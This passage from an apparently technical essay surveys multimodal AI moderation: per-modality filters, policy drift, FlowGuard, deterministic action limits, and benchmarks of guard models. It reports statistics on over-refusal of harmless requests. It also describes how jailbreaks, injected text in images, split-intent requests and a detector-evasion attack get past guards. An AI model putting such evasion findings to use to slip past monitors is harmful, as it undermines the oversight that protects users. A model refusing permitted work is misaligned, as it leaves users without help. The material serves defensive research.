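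The system can instead send the detectors' findings to a final arbiter, usually another model. Unlike the simple rule, an arbiter can overrule a detector that wrongly flags an input. It could clear the locked-out user's question, for instance, if it has the content of her voice note. An arbiter that receives only labels and scores cannot recover a tone of voice or a page layout that an earlier conversion removed. If it receives the original question, photo and recording, it reads them jointly, and the operator has in effect added an omni-modal guard to the separate detectors.

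### How policies drift apart

Suppose the text, image and audio teams at a company all start with the same definition of harassment. After an incident, the text team expands its definition to include threats to publish someone's home address. The image team plans to do the same next quarter, while the audio team depends on a supplier whose classifier has no such category. As an unintended result, the company now blocks the threat when someone types it but not when someone photographs a handwritten copy or reads it aloud.

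Upkeep grows quickly. With four modalities, ten categories of harm and separate thresholds for inputs and outputs, the company must maintain 80 thresholds. A change to one category can affect eight of them, perhaps across four teams.

Even OpenAI uses different categories to test each of its own services. The Sora 2 tests put extremism and hate together, while the Images 2.5 tests separate them and add categories for abuse and for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. The GPT-Live tests also covered fraud, personal data and emotional dependence, according to Expansión's *ChatGPT sonará más humano* (2026). These lists are for testing and are not complete policies, and some of the differences are sensible, since a user is more likely to become dependent on a voice companion than on an image generator. But the published results cannot show whether OpenAI controls hate equally well in images and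 video, because the video tests combine it with extremism.

Some differences between modalities are deliberate. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that the company made its video policies stricter than its image policies because Sora's output was more realistic and included motion and sound. OpenAI also restricted erotic and violent speech from GPT-4o on the grounds that such content may be more harmful aloud than in writing. Both decisions conflict with the principle that the same content should get the same verdict in any modality. A supporter of separate defences could reply that a threat in a human voice is not really the same content as a typed one. That position is reasonable, but a company that takes it needs to record which differences it chose, or it won't be able to tell them from differences that developed unintentionally.

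Running the same tests in each modality can help find unintended differences. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used synthetic speech to turn its written safety tests into audio. The model scored 0.95 on text and 0.93 on audio for avoiding unsafe answers, and 0.81 and 0.82 for not refusing harmless requests. These scores measure the model's own behaviour rather than the filters around it, but a company could test its filters the same way. The method works best for comparing how words are treated in each modality. OpenAI warned that synthetic speech may not represent the intonation, background noise and overlapping voices of real use. For GPT-Live, it added tests based on recordings from users who had agreed to share them.

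New formats can also make it unclear which team is responsible. Images 2.6, which OpenAI released in November 2026, can produce animated GIFs by generating a series of frames. A GIF is an image file, but its meaning may depend on the order of its frames, as in a video. If a company assigns GIFs to its image team, a classifier for still pictures might approve every frame, and the video team's checks would never run.

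## The case for combining the two, or for relying on neither

An animated GIF can get past both an image team and a video team when neither team's rules cover it. A company could close this gap by writing all its rules in one place and leaving the checks where they are. Two other proposals rely less on filters around the model. One monitors the model at the point where text and images merge, and the other limits what the system can do, regardless of its input.

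### One policy, many enforcers

In a combined design, a central team writes the policy and publishes it in numbered versions. Copies of an enforcement program run beside each application, or beside each modality's detector, and apply the latest policy version they have received. Requests that mix modalities also go through a check that examines the modalities together.

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes the first two parts of this arrangement for industrial agents. Central services manage the policy and its versions, while the programs that allow or block an action run close to the agents and their tools. Such a program may be part of the agent's software, a local proxy that relays the agent's traffic, or a small separate program that runs alongside the agent (a "sidecar").

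A central policy can allow rules to differ. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), each agent has its own list of permitted topics, which its team edits in a central registry. All the agents share one blocklist of attack patterns, so a pattern discovered in one agent has to be added only once. A company could treat modalities the same way, with one definition of harassment and separate thresholds for speech and pictures. The text team could then no longer expand the definition alone. But if the audio supplier's classifier has no category for threats to publish an address, a central rule against such threats still won't block spoken ones.

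The proposals differ on whether the local programs should decide anything. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that they shouldn't. If a firewall, an identity service, a device check and a data classifier each have their own policy engine, one automated task can produce four separate decisions and four logs. The paper proposes a single decision point with access to the user's intent and the session so far. The other systems only carry out its decisions and add their results to one shared record. This prevents conflicting decisions, but every decision again depends on one component. Local decisions avoid that dependence, but local copies may apply different rules.

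Either way, the enforcers have to be in place. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) is modelled on Ethane, an earlier network design in which a central controller turned written policy into simple rules for switches. Ethane's designers argued that a policy works only if all traffic passes through an enforcement point. With fifty applications, this has to be true of every one, and if a developer launches one without its sidecar, the policy isn't enforced there. *Rethinking Agent Security* therefore proposes enforcing the rules in the network, where an agent can't skip them. This works better for rules about which services an agent may contact than for judgements about what a photo means.

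The joint check needs a reliable way to recognize a mixed request, and counting attachments isn't enough. The locked-out user could send her photo in one message and her question in the next, so each message would contain only one modality. A screenshot is one image file, but much of its meaning may be in the text it shows. The program that routes requests therefore has to check everything the model will receive, including earlier turns of the conversation. If the joint check breaks, the local checks still run, but each examines only its own part of the request.

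### When copies hold different versions

Suppose a company publishes version 12 of its policy, and 10% of the copies still run version 11. A user whose request version 12 blocks can simply try again. If each attempt goes to a copy at random, the chance of reaching an old one at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.9^n

or 41% after five attempts and 65% after ten. Requests with several parts have a related problem. If a request passes through three detectors, and each has an independent 10% chance of being out of date, 27% of such requests will get at least one old check.

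A mixture of versions can also be weaker than either version alone. Suppose the text filter in version 11 blocks every question about opening a door without a key. Too many locked-out users complain, so version 12 removes that rule and has the joint check decide from the whole request. If the text filter updates first, the joint check still has no rule about doors, and the burglary request described earlier gets through. If the joint check updates first, the text filter at worst keeps refusing locked-out users for a while. The company should therefore release the change in two steps, removing the old rule only after confirming that every copy has the new one.

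*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) calls for complete records of active policies and for updates that don't require a restart. If every verdict carries the version number of the policy behind it, an investigator can tell whether a failure came from an outdated copy or a badly written rule.

An operator can also set an expiry time, such as an hour, after which a copy refuses traffic until it gets a newer policy. This prevents any request from being handled under rules more than an hour old. However, if the central publishing service is down for longer than that, every copy stops, and the company is again dependent on a central service, which it wanted to avoid. PayPal's gateway instead keeps using the last good version when a new one fails to load. The better choice depends on whether an hour of old rules would do more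 harm than an hour without service.

### Defences where the modalities meet

In their survey, Li and colleagues argue that defending each modality separately doesn't scale and fits poorly with the way multimodal models work. An attacker rarely tampers with every modality at once, so applying every defence to every input wastes effort. Aggressive filtering can also disrupt the way the inputs fit together. If an image filter removes a photo of a door, for example, the model still receives "How do I open this without the key?" but can't tell what "this" is.

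Li and colleagues want defences that make no assumption about which modality an attacker will use, and that also cover the shared embedding and fusion stages, where the model aligns and combines its inputs. Developers could train a model to keep its internal representations of matching text and images close together. A model could also give less weight to an input that appears unreliable and use overlapping information from the others. If someone had altered the photo, the voice note might still show that the user was outside her own house.

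Some methods in the survey intervene while the model is running. One group adjusts the model's internal representations to steer it away from a harmful answer, and another method removes harmful tokens in the layers its designers found most vulnerable. The survey gives sound reasons to work at these stages, but it doesn't test an internal defence against a set of separate filters. Most of the research it covers concerns images and text, although Li and colleagues expect their main ideas to apply to sound and video.

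### FlowGuard

*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison. Its detector, FlowGuard, assumes that a harmless picture and question usually help explain each other, so the model should be more certain about its answer when it has both. A manipulated input tends to break this pattern.

FlowGuard runs the model three times: on the text alone, on the image with a neutral instruction such as "Describe this image", and on the two together. A language model produces its answer token by token, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible one. FlowGuard uses only the probabilities for the first token of the answer. Call these three sets of probabilities *P*(text), *P*(image) and *P*(both). FlowGuard calculates four numbers from them:

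- The influence of the image: the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *P*(both) from *P*(text), which is large if adding the image makes likely an answer that was unlikely from the text alone.
- The influence of the text: the same divergence, measured from *P*(image).
- Agreement: 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between *P*(text) and *P*(image), which is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.
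- Synergy: the reduction in uncertainty when the model has both inputs.

The formula for synergy is

*S* = [*H*(text) + *H*(image)] / 2 − *H*(both)

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the text alone leaves two equally likely first tokens, its entropy is 1 bit. If the image alone leaves four, its entropy is 2 bits. If the two together leave only one, the entropy is 0 and *S* is 1.5. A negative *S* means that combining the inputs made the model less certain.

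An isolation forest, a standard algorithm, then tests whether the four numbers are unusual. It repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that are separated from the rest after only a few splits. Yeon and colleagues trained it on 10,000 ordinary image-question pairs and no attacks, so it should not depend on recognizing a particular attack.

The main test used LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, and three collections of harmful requests. It included nine published attacks, three that work through text, three through images and three through both. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer, and a request that the detector flagged counted as a failure. The table gives average success rates on one of the three collections, MM-SafetyBench.

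| Defence | Attacks through text | Attacks through images | Attacks through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 63.7% | 92.6% |
| CIDER | 49.0% | 13.2% | 23.0% |
| ECSO | 52.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.9% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| FlowGuard | 11.7% | 6.6% | 8.7% |

CIDER and ECSO focus on the image. CIDER compares it with a cleaned-up version, and ECSO replaces it with a caption if the model's first answer seems harmful. Both worked fairly well against image attacks but hardly at all against text attacks. Llama Guard 4, a guard model that reads text and images together, was the best defence against text attacks. On VLSU, a collection in which the harm can come from the combination of text and image, attacks using both succeeded 23.7% of the time on average against Llama Guard 4 and 8.7% against FlowGuard.

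FlowGuard wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless requests. On harmless questions that sound sensitive, accuracy was 82.1% for the unprotected model, 79.5% with FlowGuard and 74.8% with Llama Guard 4. The three runs took about 1.3 seconds per request.

Synergy was the most useful of the four numbers. On VLSU, using only the agreement between the text and the image gave a result worse than chance. A defence that only checked whether a picture matched its caption would probably do badly on requests like those in VLSU.

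Yeon and colleagues also tested attacks designed to evade FlowGuard. Without evasion, the attack succeeded against the model 94.5% of the time but was easy to flag. Once it was strong enough at evasion that FlowGuard classified its inputs as normal, its success rate fell to 6.8%. This is encouraging, but the attack steered its inputs towards the average of the harmless examples instead of targeting the detector's actual score, so a more direct attack might do better.

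### What FlowGuard needs and what it leaves out

FlowGuard monitors how a model combines its inputs using only the probabilities for the next token, so it doesn't need the model's weights or internal activity. Some vendors provide these probabilities for the most likely tokens, and with such partial data from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the average attack success rate was 10.4%. A gateway that sends each request three times could therefore use FlowGuard with any vendor that returns enough probabilities, but not with one that returns only the answer.

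The detector also has to be trained separately for each model. PayPal's gateway would need more than 100 detectors, and a new one whenever a vendor released a new model. FlowGuard handles only one image and one piece of text in a single turn, so adding the locked-out user's voice note would require at least a fourth run and new formulas for three sources.

A more basic limit is that FlowGuard detects unusual combinations and doesn't apply a policy. An operator can't instruct it to allow medical nudity and block other nudity, and a flag doesn't identify the rule that a request broke. Yeon and colleagues warn that it may disproportionately flag rare but legitimate inputs. It could also miss harmful ones. In the burglary request, the question, the photo and the voice note fit together well, so the model might process them just as it would a harmless request. FlowGuard did reduce the success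 of plain harmful requests, with no attack added, from 38.2% to 3.2%, so it doesn't only detect manipulation. But a company that has to enforce a written policy would still need a guard model alongside it, and Yeon and colleagues also present it as one part of a larger set of defences.

### Fixed limits on what the system may do

All the defences so far depend on judging content, and any of those judgements can be wrong. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that this is not good enough for an agent that reads material from strangers, has access to private data and can act on the outside world. Such an agent receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the sequence proves where each token came from. A model can learn to tell instructions from other text by their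 wording, but an attacker can imitate the wording. Training can make the imitation less likely to work, but Bhattarai and Vu conclude that it can't guarantee that the imitation will fail. The same applies to a guard model that reads the same mixed text.

They therefore propose to treat the model as untrusted and put ordinary, deterministic software between it and its tools. The software has three parts:

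- The operator lists every action the agent may take. The model can only propose an action from the list. A checker that contains no AI looks up the rules and allows or denies the proposal, and a separate program carries out what it allows.
- Every piece of data carries a label, such as untrusted, internal or confidential. The software stops confidential data from moving to a less protected place, such as an outgoing email, unless someone explicitly releases it.
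- The part of the system that reads untrusted documents and images can't use powerful tools. The part that can use them receives only labelled summaries or extracted fields.

Suppose words in a photo lead the locked-out user's assistant to propose emailing her address to a stranger. The checker blocks the email because the address is confidential. It would do the same if the words had come from a recording or a web page, so having a separate filter for each modality matters much less for this kind of harm.

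The guarantee holds only if the checker works correctly, every action passes through it and the rules are right. The second condition is complete mediation again, and Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that the third is difficult. They recommend that operators start with strict rules and add explicit exceptions. One of their sample rules denies access to confidential data straight after the agent has read something untrusted, unless the user confirms. An assistant that had just read a locksmith's website would have to ask the user before looking up her address to book a visit. This is a reasonable precaution, but people who are asked too often learn to click "yes" without thinking.

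Bhattarai and Vu also reply to the objection that a fixed list of actions is too restrictive. They argue that every useful deployment restricts its agent somehow, and that an explicit list is better than restrictions the model has to infer. They set targets for a working system: no forbidden actions through the controlled tools, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked, less than a 10% drop in completed tasks, and a typical delay below 50 milliseconds per authorization. They report no tests against these targets, so it is unknown how much a fixed list would reduce an agent's usefulness.

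### Labels on text from images and speech

Labels are especially important when a system converts one modality into another, because words from a photo or a recording may look exactly like something the user typed once they join the prompt. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) argues that systems often treat such text as neutral when it should be untrusted. The paper proposes that each piece of converted text carry a record of its origin and permitted uses, and that the system check this record before the text can affect a plan, a tool call or stored memory. A sign reading "Deliveries: call this number" could then help the assistant describe the photo, but could not by itself cause a phone call.

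The label has to stay outside the text that the model reads. If the system writes "this came from an image" into the prompt, the label becomes more tokens, which an attacker can imitate. Models that take in pictures directly may read a sign without ever producing a separate piece of text to label, so the label would have to cover the whole image and everything the model derives from it. Schwarz's experiments used only text, and he has not yet tested the system he proposes, so the case for his labels rests on his reasoning.

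### The claim of diminishing returns

Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, offer a mathematical argument for limits of this kind, which they call the Structural Defense Asymmetry. They adapt a formula from communication theory for the amount of information that a noisy channel can carry:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *γ*)

Here *C* is "harm capacity", the maximum rate at which an attacker can push the system into unauthorized behaviour. *B* is the range of actions and data flows the system permits, and *γ* is the strength of the attack relative to noise. Model-level defences, such as cleaning up an image or training the model to resist attacks, reduce *γ*, while restrictions on actions reduce *B*.

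Halving *B* reduces harm capacity more than halving *γ* does, because harm capacity is proportional to *B* but grows only logarithmically with *γ*. If *B* is 10, a weak attack with *γ* = 15 has a harm capacity of 40, and cutting *γ* to 7 reduces it to 30. A strong attack with *γ* = 1,023 has a harm capacity of 100, and cutting *γ* to 511 reduces it only to 90. Halving *B* halves the harm capacity in both cases, and if *B* is zero for some action, no attack can cause that action.

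This result depends almost entirely on the choice of formula. Sun and colleagues support the logarithm with research on how much data robust training needs, but they don't measure harm capacity in a real system. The formula also leaves out how much each defence reduces the system's usefulness. Halving what an assistant may do could make it useless, but users might not notice a defence that halves the strength of an attack. The strongest part of the argument, that an attacker can't use an action the system doesn't have, is true regardless of the formula.

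Their experiments do not test fixed limits either, because the "system-level" defences they measured were filters and detectors, which judge content and can be wrong. Adding a safety filter to image clean-up reduced the success rate of one group of attacks to 2.5% or less. Against instructions hidden in text, one filter based on a language model stopped nearly every attack but wrongly flagged 69% of harmless inputs, while the best detector caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1%. These results support placing a good filter outside the model, as a gateway does.

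### Harm that needs no forbidden action

A limit on actions can't stop harm done through permitted actions. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that a user whose assistant may send emails can still have it send a cruel one. The checker can confirm that the assistant is allowed to write to the recipient, but it can't evaluate the message's meaning.

Answers are an even larger exception, because a question-answering system has to be able to produce them. If the model responds to the burglary request by explaining how to open the door, the answer itself is harmful, even though the model has called no tool and moved no confidential data. An operator could prevent this by stopping the system from discussing locks at all, but then it couldn't help a user who is locked out of her own house. To help her and refuse the burglar, some part of the system still has to judge the question, the photo and the voice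 note together.

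## Can separate checks detect harm that lies only in the combination?

Separate checks can miss a harmful multimodal request for two unrelated reasons. The first is the coverage gap described earlier, where part of the request reaches the model without passing through a detector that can read it. The second is that the harm may lie only in the combination, as with the burglar's question, photo and voice note, so every detector can work correctly and still find nothing harmful. An operator can close a coverage gap by adding a detector for the missing modality, but that won't catch harm that lies only in the combination. An operator who sees only the miss rate can't tell which failure occurred and may choose the wrong remedy.

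### The same request as text and as an image

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) isolated a coverage gap by submitting 100 plainly worded harmful requests twice, once as typed text and once as an image of the same words. They disguised nothing, so a guard that could read both forms had the same evidence each time. Of the guard models they tested, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 8B (the one in Cloudflare's gateway) accept only text, while GuardReasoner-VL also accepts images.

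The researchers also submitted 200 harmless requests in both forms. Half were ordinary, and half were difficult cases that guards tend to block by mistake. The table shows how many requests out of 100 each guard blocked.

| Guard | Form of the request | Harmful | Difficult harmless | Ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
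| Llama Guard 3 8B | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

The two text guards gave the same verdict on all 300 images, whether the request was harmful or harmless. Neither has an image input, and the test software removed the picture before calling them. The results on harmful requests alone could look like very poor accuracy on images, but an inaccurate guard would still react to its input. On typed requests, the same guards separated harmful from ordinary content well.

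Zhang and colleagues therefore call the guards blind rather than inaccurate. Retraining or a lower threshold might improve an inaccurate guard, but neither can help one that never receives the content. For images of plain words, running text recognition first and passing the result to a text guard might be enough, although the researchers did not test this. GuardReasoner-VL did close the gap and separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in images as in text, but it blocked most of the difficult harmless requests in both forms.

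### Refusals that hide the gap

A gap in a guard's coverage can go unnoticed because the protected model also refuses some requests. Zhang and colleagues put the guards in front of InternVL3-8B, an open model that accepts text and images. The system refused all 100 harmful images with the multimodal guard, GuardReasoner-VL, and 91 with the text guard, WildGuard. Because these totals include the model's own refusals, they make the text guard look nearly as good as the multimodal one.

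The totals combine refusals from the guard and from the model. The researchers could count the two separately because a guard that blocks a request replaces the model's answer with a fixed message. GuardReasoner-VL accounted for 99 of its system's 100 refusals, while WildGuard accounted for none of its system's 91.

The difference became visible with Pixtral-12B, which refuses less often. Without a guard, it gave harmful answers to 60% of the image requests. The rate was 59% with WildGuard, 61% with Llama Guard 3 and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL. But WildGuard cut the rate for typed requests from 45% to zero.

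This matters for a gateway, which is sold partly on the promise that a company can change models without changing its protection. A company that tested WildGuard only with InternVL3 could switch to Pixtral and lose most of its protection against image requests, even though the guard worked as before. To find the gap before switching, the company would have to count how many requests the guard itself blocks in each modality.

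A guard's share of refusals can also be misleading for text. When Zhang and colleagues tested WildGuard on disguised text requests, it accounted for 41% to 45% of all refusals. When they gave it the undisguised requests, which a guard in real use would not have, its share rose to 99%.

### A harmless sentence and a harmless photo

*OmniGuard* gives the example of the sentence "I want to fly" paired with a photo of a person standing on a rooftop. Each is harmless alone, but together they may express suicidal intent.

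Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests. The sentence occurs in 1% of them, the photo occurs in 1%, and the two are independent. Then 100 requests contain the sentence, 100 contain the photo, and on average one contains both:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

Suppose also that only this one request is harmful. If the text filter blocks the sentence and the image filter blocks the photo, the service stops 100 + 100 − 1 = 199 requests, 198 of them harmless. If both filters treat their part as safe, they stop no harmless requests but miss the harmful one. Blocking only the photo would catch the harmful request and stop fewer harmless ones, but still 99 of them.

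A finer threshold doesn't help, because the image filter gives the rooftop photo the same score whatever the text. It must block all 100 of these photos or none.

Independence is a simplification, since people who send rooftop photos probably mention flying or falling more often than others do. If ten of the 100 photos came with the sentence, and all ten pairs were harmful, blocking every request that contained either part would stop 190 requests to catch ten. In practice, some of the pairs would be innocent, such as when the photo shows someone in a superhero costume.

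### What an arbiter needs to know

Separate detectors can solve the rooftop case if they report what they found and leave the judgement to a final arbiter. The text detector reports a wish to fly, the image detector reports a person on a rooftop, and the arbiter blocks the request only if it receives both reports. This rule catches the harmful request and blocks no harmless ones. A simple sum is enough to implement it, with each report adding one point and the arbiter blocking any request that scores more than 1.5.

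The method also tolerates some errors. Suppose each detector recognizes its feature 90% of the time and wrongly reports it in 1% of the requests that lack it. If these errors are independent, the arbiter has an 81% chance of catching the harmful request and stops about three harmless ones instead of 198.

Ordinary harm scores would not work here, because an image classifier trained to score harm might give the rooftop photo the same low score as a photo of a garden. The arbiter could not then tell the two photos apart, however it weighted the scores.

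The drawback is that somebody has to choose the features in advance. *OmniGuard* also describes a video of police on patrol paired with the question "How to overcome obstacles", which together suggest a criminal motive. A detector built to report rooftops would miss the patrol. If a text detector and an image detector could each report 1,000 features, there would be a million possible pairs, too many to write a rule for each.

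An operator could instead pass the arbiter a much richer signal, such as an encoder's vectors, and train it on examples. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that this can work. The researchers built 600 groups of four combinations, pairing a safe scene and a hazardous scene with a request to act and a request to describe. Only the request to act paired with the hazardous scene is harmful. For instance, asking how to serve a dish is harmful if the photo shows spoiled food but harmless if it shows fresh food, while asking for a description is harmless in both cases.

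A rule that uses only the text must give both requests to act the same score, so it can rank the harmful one first in at most half the groups. A rule that uses only the image has the same limit, because it must give both requests about the hazardous scene the same score.

The researchers then trained linear probes, which are classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal vectors. When Qwen3-VL-8B processed the image and text together, the probe ranked the harmful request first in 95.8% of groups. When the model processed them separately and the researchers joined the two sets of vectors afterwards, the figure was 93.0%. For a smaller model, SmolVLM2-2.2B, the figures were 93.0% with joint processing and 85.9% with separate processing.

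A linear probe on joined vectors adds a text score to an image score. The experiment therefore shows that adding separate scores can detect some combined harms, provided the scores were fitted to the combination in training. Processing the inputs together added only 2.8 percentage points for the larger model and 7.1 for the smaller.

This is weaker evidence for a working filter, because the requests for a description came from only eight templates and Zhang, Qiu and colleagues did not test the probes on new ones. They also trained probes on the image vectors from one public benchmark and tested them on another, where the probes' AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A better threshold could not fix this, because the probes no longer reliably ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. An arbiter trained on older harmful combinations might have the same trouble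 with newer ones.

### Patterns that no sum can detect

For some kinds of harm, no sum of separate text and image scores can distinguish harmful combinations from harmless ones. Suppose a news service forbids captions that name the wrong person. A caption names either Smith or Jones, and the photo shows one of them. The caption is wrong if it names Smith and the photo shows Jones, or the other way round, so there is harm when exactly one of two features, Smith's name and Smith's face, is present.

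Let the text score be *a*₁ when the caption names Smith and *a*₀ when it names Jones. Let the image score be *b*₁ when the photo shows Smith and *b*₀ when it shows Jones. The service blocks a post if the sum of the scores exceeds a threshold *t*. To block both kinds of wrong caption, it needs

*a*₁ + *b*₀ > *t* and *a*₀ + *b*₁ > *t*

Adding these gives *a*₀ + *a*₁ + *b*₀ + *b*₁ > 2*t*. To allow both kinds of correct caption, it needs

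*a*₁ + *b*₁ ≤ *t* and *a*₀ + *b*₀ ≤ *t*

Adding these gives *a*₀ + *a*₁ + *b*₀ + *b*₁ ≤ 2*t*, which contradicts the first result. No choice of scores, weights or threshold can meet all four conditions, so retraining the two detectors would not help.

Yeon and colleagues based FlowGuard on partial information decomposition, a theory that describes this kind of case. It divides the information two sources give about an outcome into what both give, what only one gives, and what they give only together, which is called synergy. If the four combinations of caption and photo are equally common, neither the caption nor the photo alone gives any information about whether the caption is wrong, so all the information is synergy. In the rooftop case, by contrast, the photo alone raises the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

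An arbiter that compares the two names instead of adding scores can still catch every wrong caption. The limit therefore applies to adding scores. Separate detectors can work if they report the right details to an arbiter with the right rule. A guard that reads the original inputs together has a practical advantage, because nobody has to predict which details will matter.

### How well models combine what they receive

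A model may receive all the parts of a request and still fail to combine them. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 8,187 pairs of a real image and a text, covering 15 categories of harm. The FlowGuard tests used part of the same collection. Three expert annotators rated the image alone, the text alone and the pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content touches on a harmful subject without harmful intent, such as a picture from a chemistry textbook with the question "What could we create with these mixtures?" Of the 27 possible combinations of ratings, 17 occurred.

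Palaskar and colleagues broke down the results of five models by pattern. The models had to choose one of three levels for each pair, so random guessing would get 33%. Accuracy was about 90% when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe. It fell to between 20% and 55% when both parts were safe but the pair was unsafe, so some models did worse than chance. Separate checks that blocked only unsafe parts would do worse still, even if they were perfectly accurate, because they would pass both parts and miss every one of these pairs.

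In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had rated the image and the text correctly when it received each alone, so these mistakes came from combining the two. The models also rated acceptable pairs as unsafe because one part was unsafe, much as a rule that blocks anything any detector flags would do.

The best of the 17 models in the full test had an F1 of 0.746, compared with 0.91 for the human annotators, when borderline content was counted as safe. On the more detailed three-level task, telling models to assess the image, the text and then the combination raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.458 to 0.544, but made almost no difference to the stronger models. The newest models in the test, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so current models may do better.

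Good results on other tests may not show that a model reads image and text together. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues could predict the right answers in five public safety benchmarks from the images alone. In two of them, a simple classifier that used only colour statistics separated harmful from harmless examples almost perfectly. In *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) also warn that models may rely on such single-modality shortcuts instead of understanding the joint intent.

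Combined harm can occur within one modality too. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected sets of images that are harmless individually but harmful together. A classifier that scores each image separately would miss them, however accurate it was. The table shows results for 287 harmful and 287 harmless sets.

| Model | Harmful sets flagged | Harmless sets passed |
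|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6% | 99.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 16.4% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.0% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| MiShield-8B | 92.0% | 90.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 67.3% |

The researchers tested OpenAI's moderation model as a single-image service, so they pasted each set of images into one picture. This probably lowered its score, since GPT-5.4 flagged only 58.5% of the harmful sets in that form. Lv and colleagues made MiShield by training Qwen3-VL-8B on 2,294 examples, half of them harmful, with short explanations of how the images were related. Training doubled the share of harmful sets the model flagged, which shows that it can greatly improve how well a model interprets images together. But the training and test examples came from the same collection, and AI models had generated most of the harmful sets, so MiShield may do worse on what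 people actually post.

Memes are a familiar example of harm that depends on words and a picture in the same file. In the image tests in *SingGuard* (2026), hateful memes were the hardest category for every model, and none scored above 0.87 on them.

Checking text and image together can still make a large difference when someone deliberately splits a harmful request between them. *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (Ye, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on image-editing requests in which splitting the harmful intent this way reduced a text-based guard's rejection rate from 78.2% to 4.1%, but a multimodal guard's only from 70.0% to 65.0%. The text-based guard can use only words, including any it extracts from the image, so part of its decline may come from missing visual content rather than from failing to combine the inputs.

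### The cost in harmless requests

A guard that looks for harmful combinations can also flag harmless ones. Ye and colleagues measured this for two defences in which a model reviews the whole request before editing an image. One makes a general judgement, and the other works out the complete edit before judging it. They tested each with a strict and a relaxed safety rule, on harmful split requests and on 100 harmless ones.

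| Defence | Safety rule | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General judgement | Strict | 68.4% | 56% |
| Works out the edit first | Strict | 93.1% | 89% |
| General judgement | Relaxed | 48.7% | 45% |
| Works out the edit first | Relaxed | 66.8% | 40% |

Under the strict rule, the second defence rejected nearly all requests, including harmless ones, so the 93.1% is less impressive than it looks. The defence was more useful under the relaxed rule, where the gap between its rejection rates for harmful and harmless requests widened from 4 to 27 percentage points, but it still rejected two in five harmless edits.

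Palaskar and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they changed a model's instructions. With instructions that stressed avoiding harm, Gemini 1.5 refused 90.8% of unsafe requests and 62.4% of borderline ones, which it should have answered. Instructions that stressed helpfulness cut refusals of borderline requests to 10.4%, but refusals of unsafe ones also fell, to 53.9%. The instructions mostly changed how cautious the model was overall and did little to help it tell the two groups apart.

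When harmful combinations are rare, a guard with even a modest false positive rate blocks many harmless requests for each harmful one it catches. MiShield wrongly flagged 9.8% of the harmless sets in its test. At that rate, a joint guard that examined all 10,000 requests in the rooftop example would block about 980 harmless ones to catch one harmful one, while a rule that blocked every request containing either part would block 198. Real traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, because Lv and colleagues included the harmless sets to test whether models read harm into innocent combinations.

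The operator could reduce false alarms by using separate detectors to choose which requests the joint guard examines. In the rooftop example, the guard would examine only the 199 requests that contain the sentence or the photo. At the same error rate, it would block about 19 harmless requests and still have a 92% chance of catching the harmful one. The true number of false alarms might be higher, since these requests are harder to judge than average. This arrangement also has the same weakness as feature lists, because a harmful combination that no detector had been built to detect would never reach the joint guard.

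## Does a single guard protect every modality equally well?

An omni-modal guard can apply the same policy to every modality and still be much less accurate in one than in another. Suppose it misses 5% of typed threats and 50% of spoken ones. Its average miss rate on an even mix is 27.5%, but an attacker who discovers the difference will use only speech and get through half the time.

### What the main products cover

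OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails can each check text and images through one service. The table shows what their content filters cover, with the date of the documentation.

| Service | Modalities | Harm categories | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Text and images; no audio or video | Text only: hate, harassment, illicit activity (each with a violent or threatening subtype) and sexual content involving minors. Other categories also cover images | Modalities: May and August 2026. Categories: January 2026 |
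| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Text and images; no images with embedded video | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, for both text and images | July 2026 |

Google's Model Armor, described earlier, has no audio support either, so none of the three could check the locked-out user's voice note.

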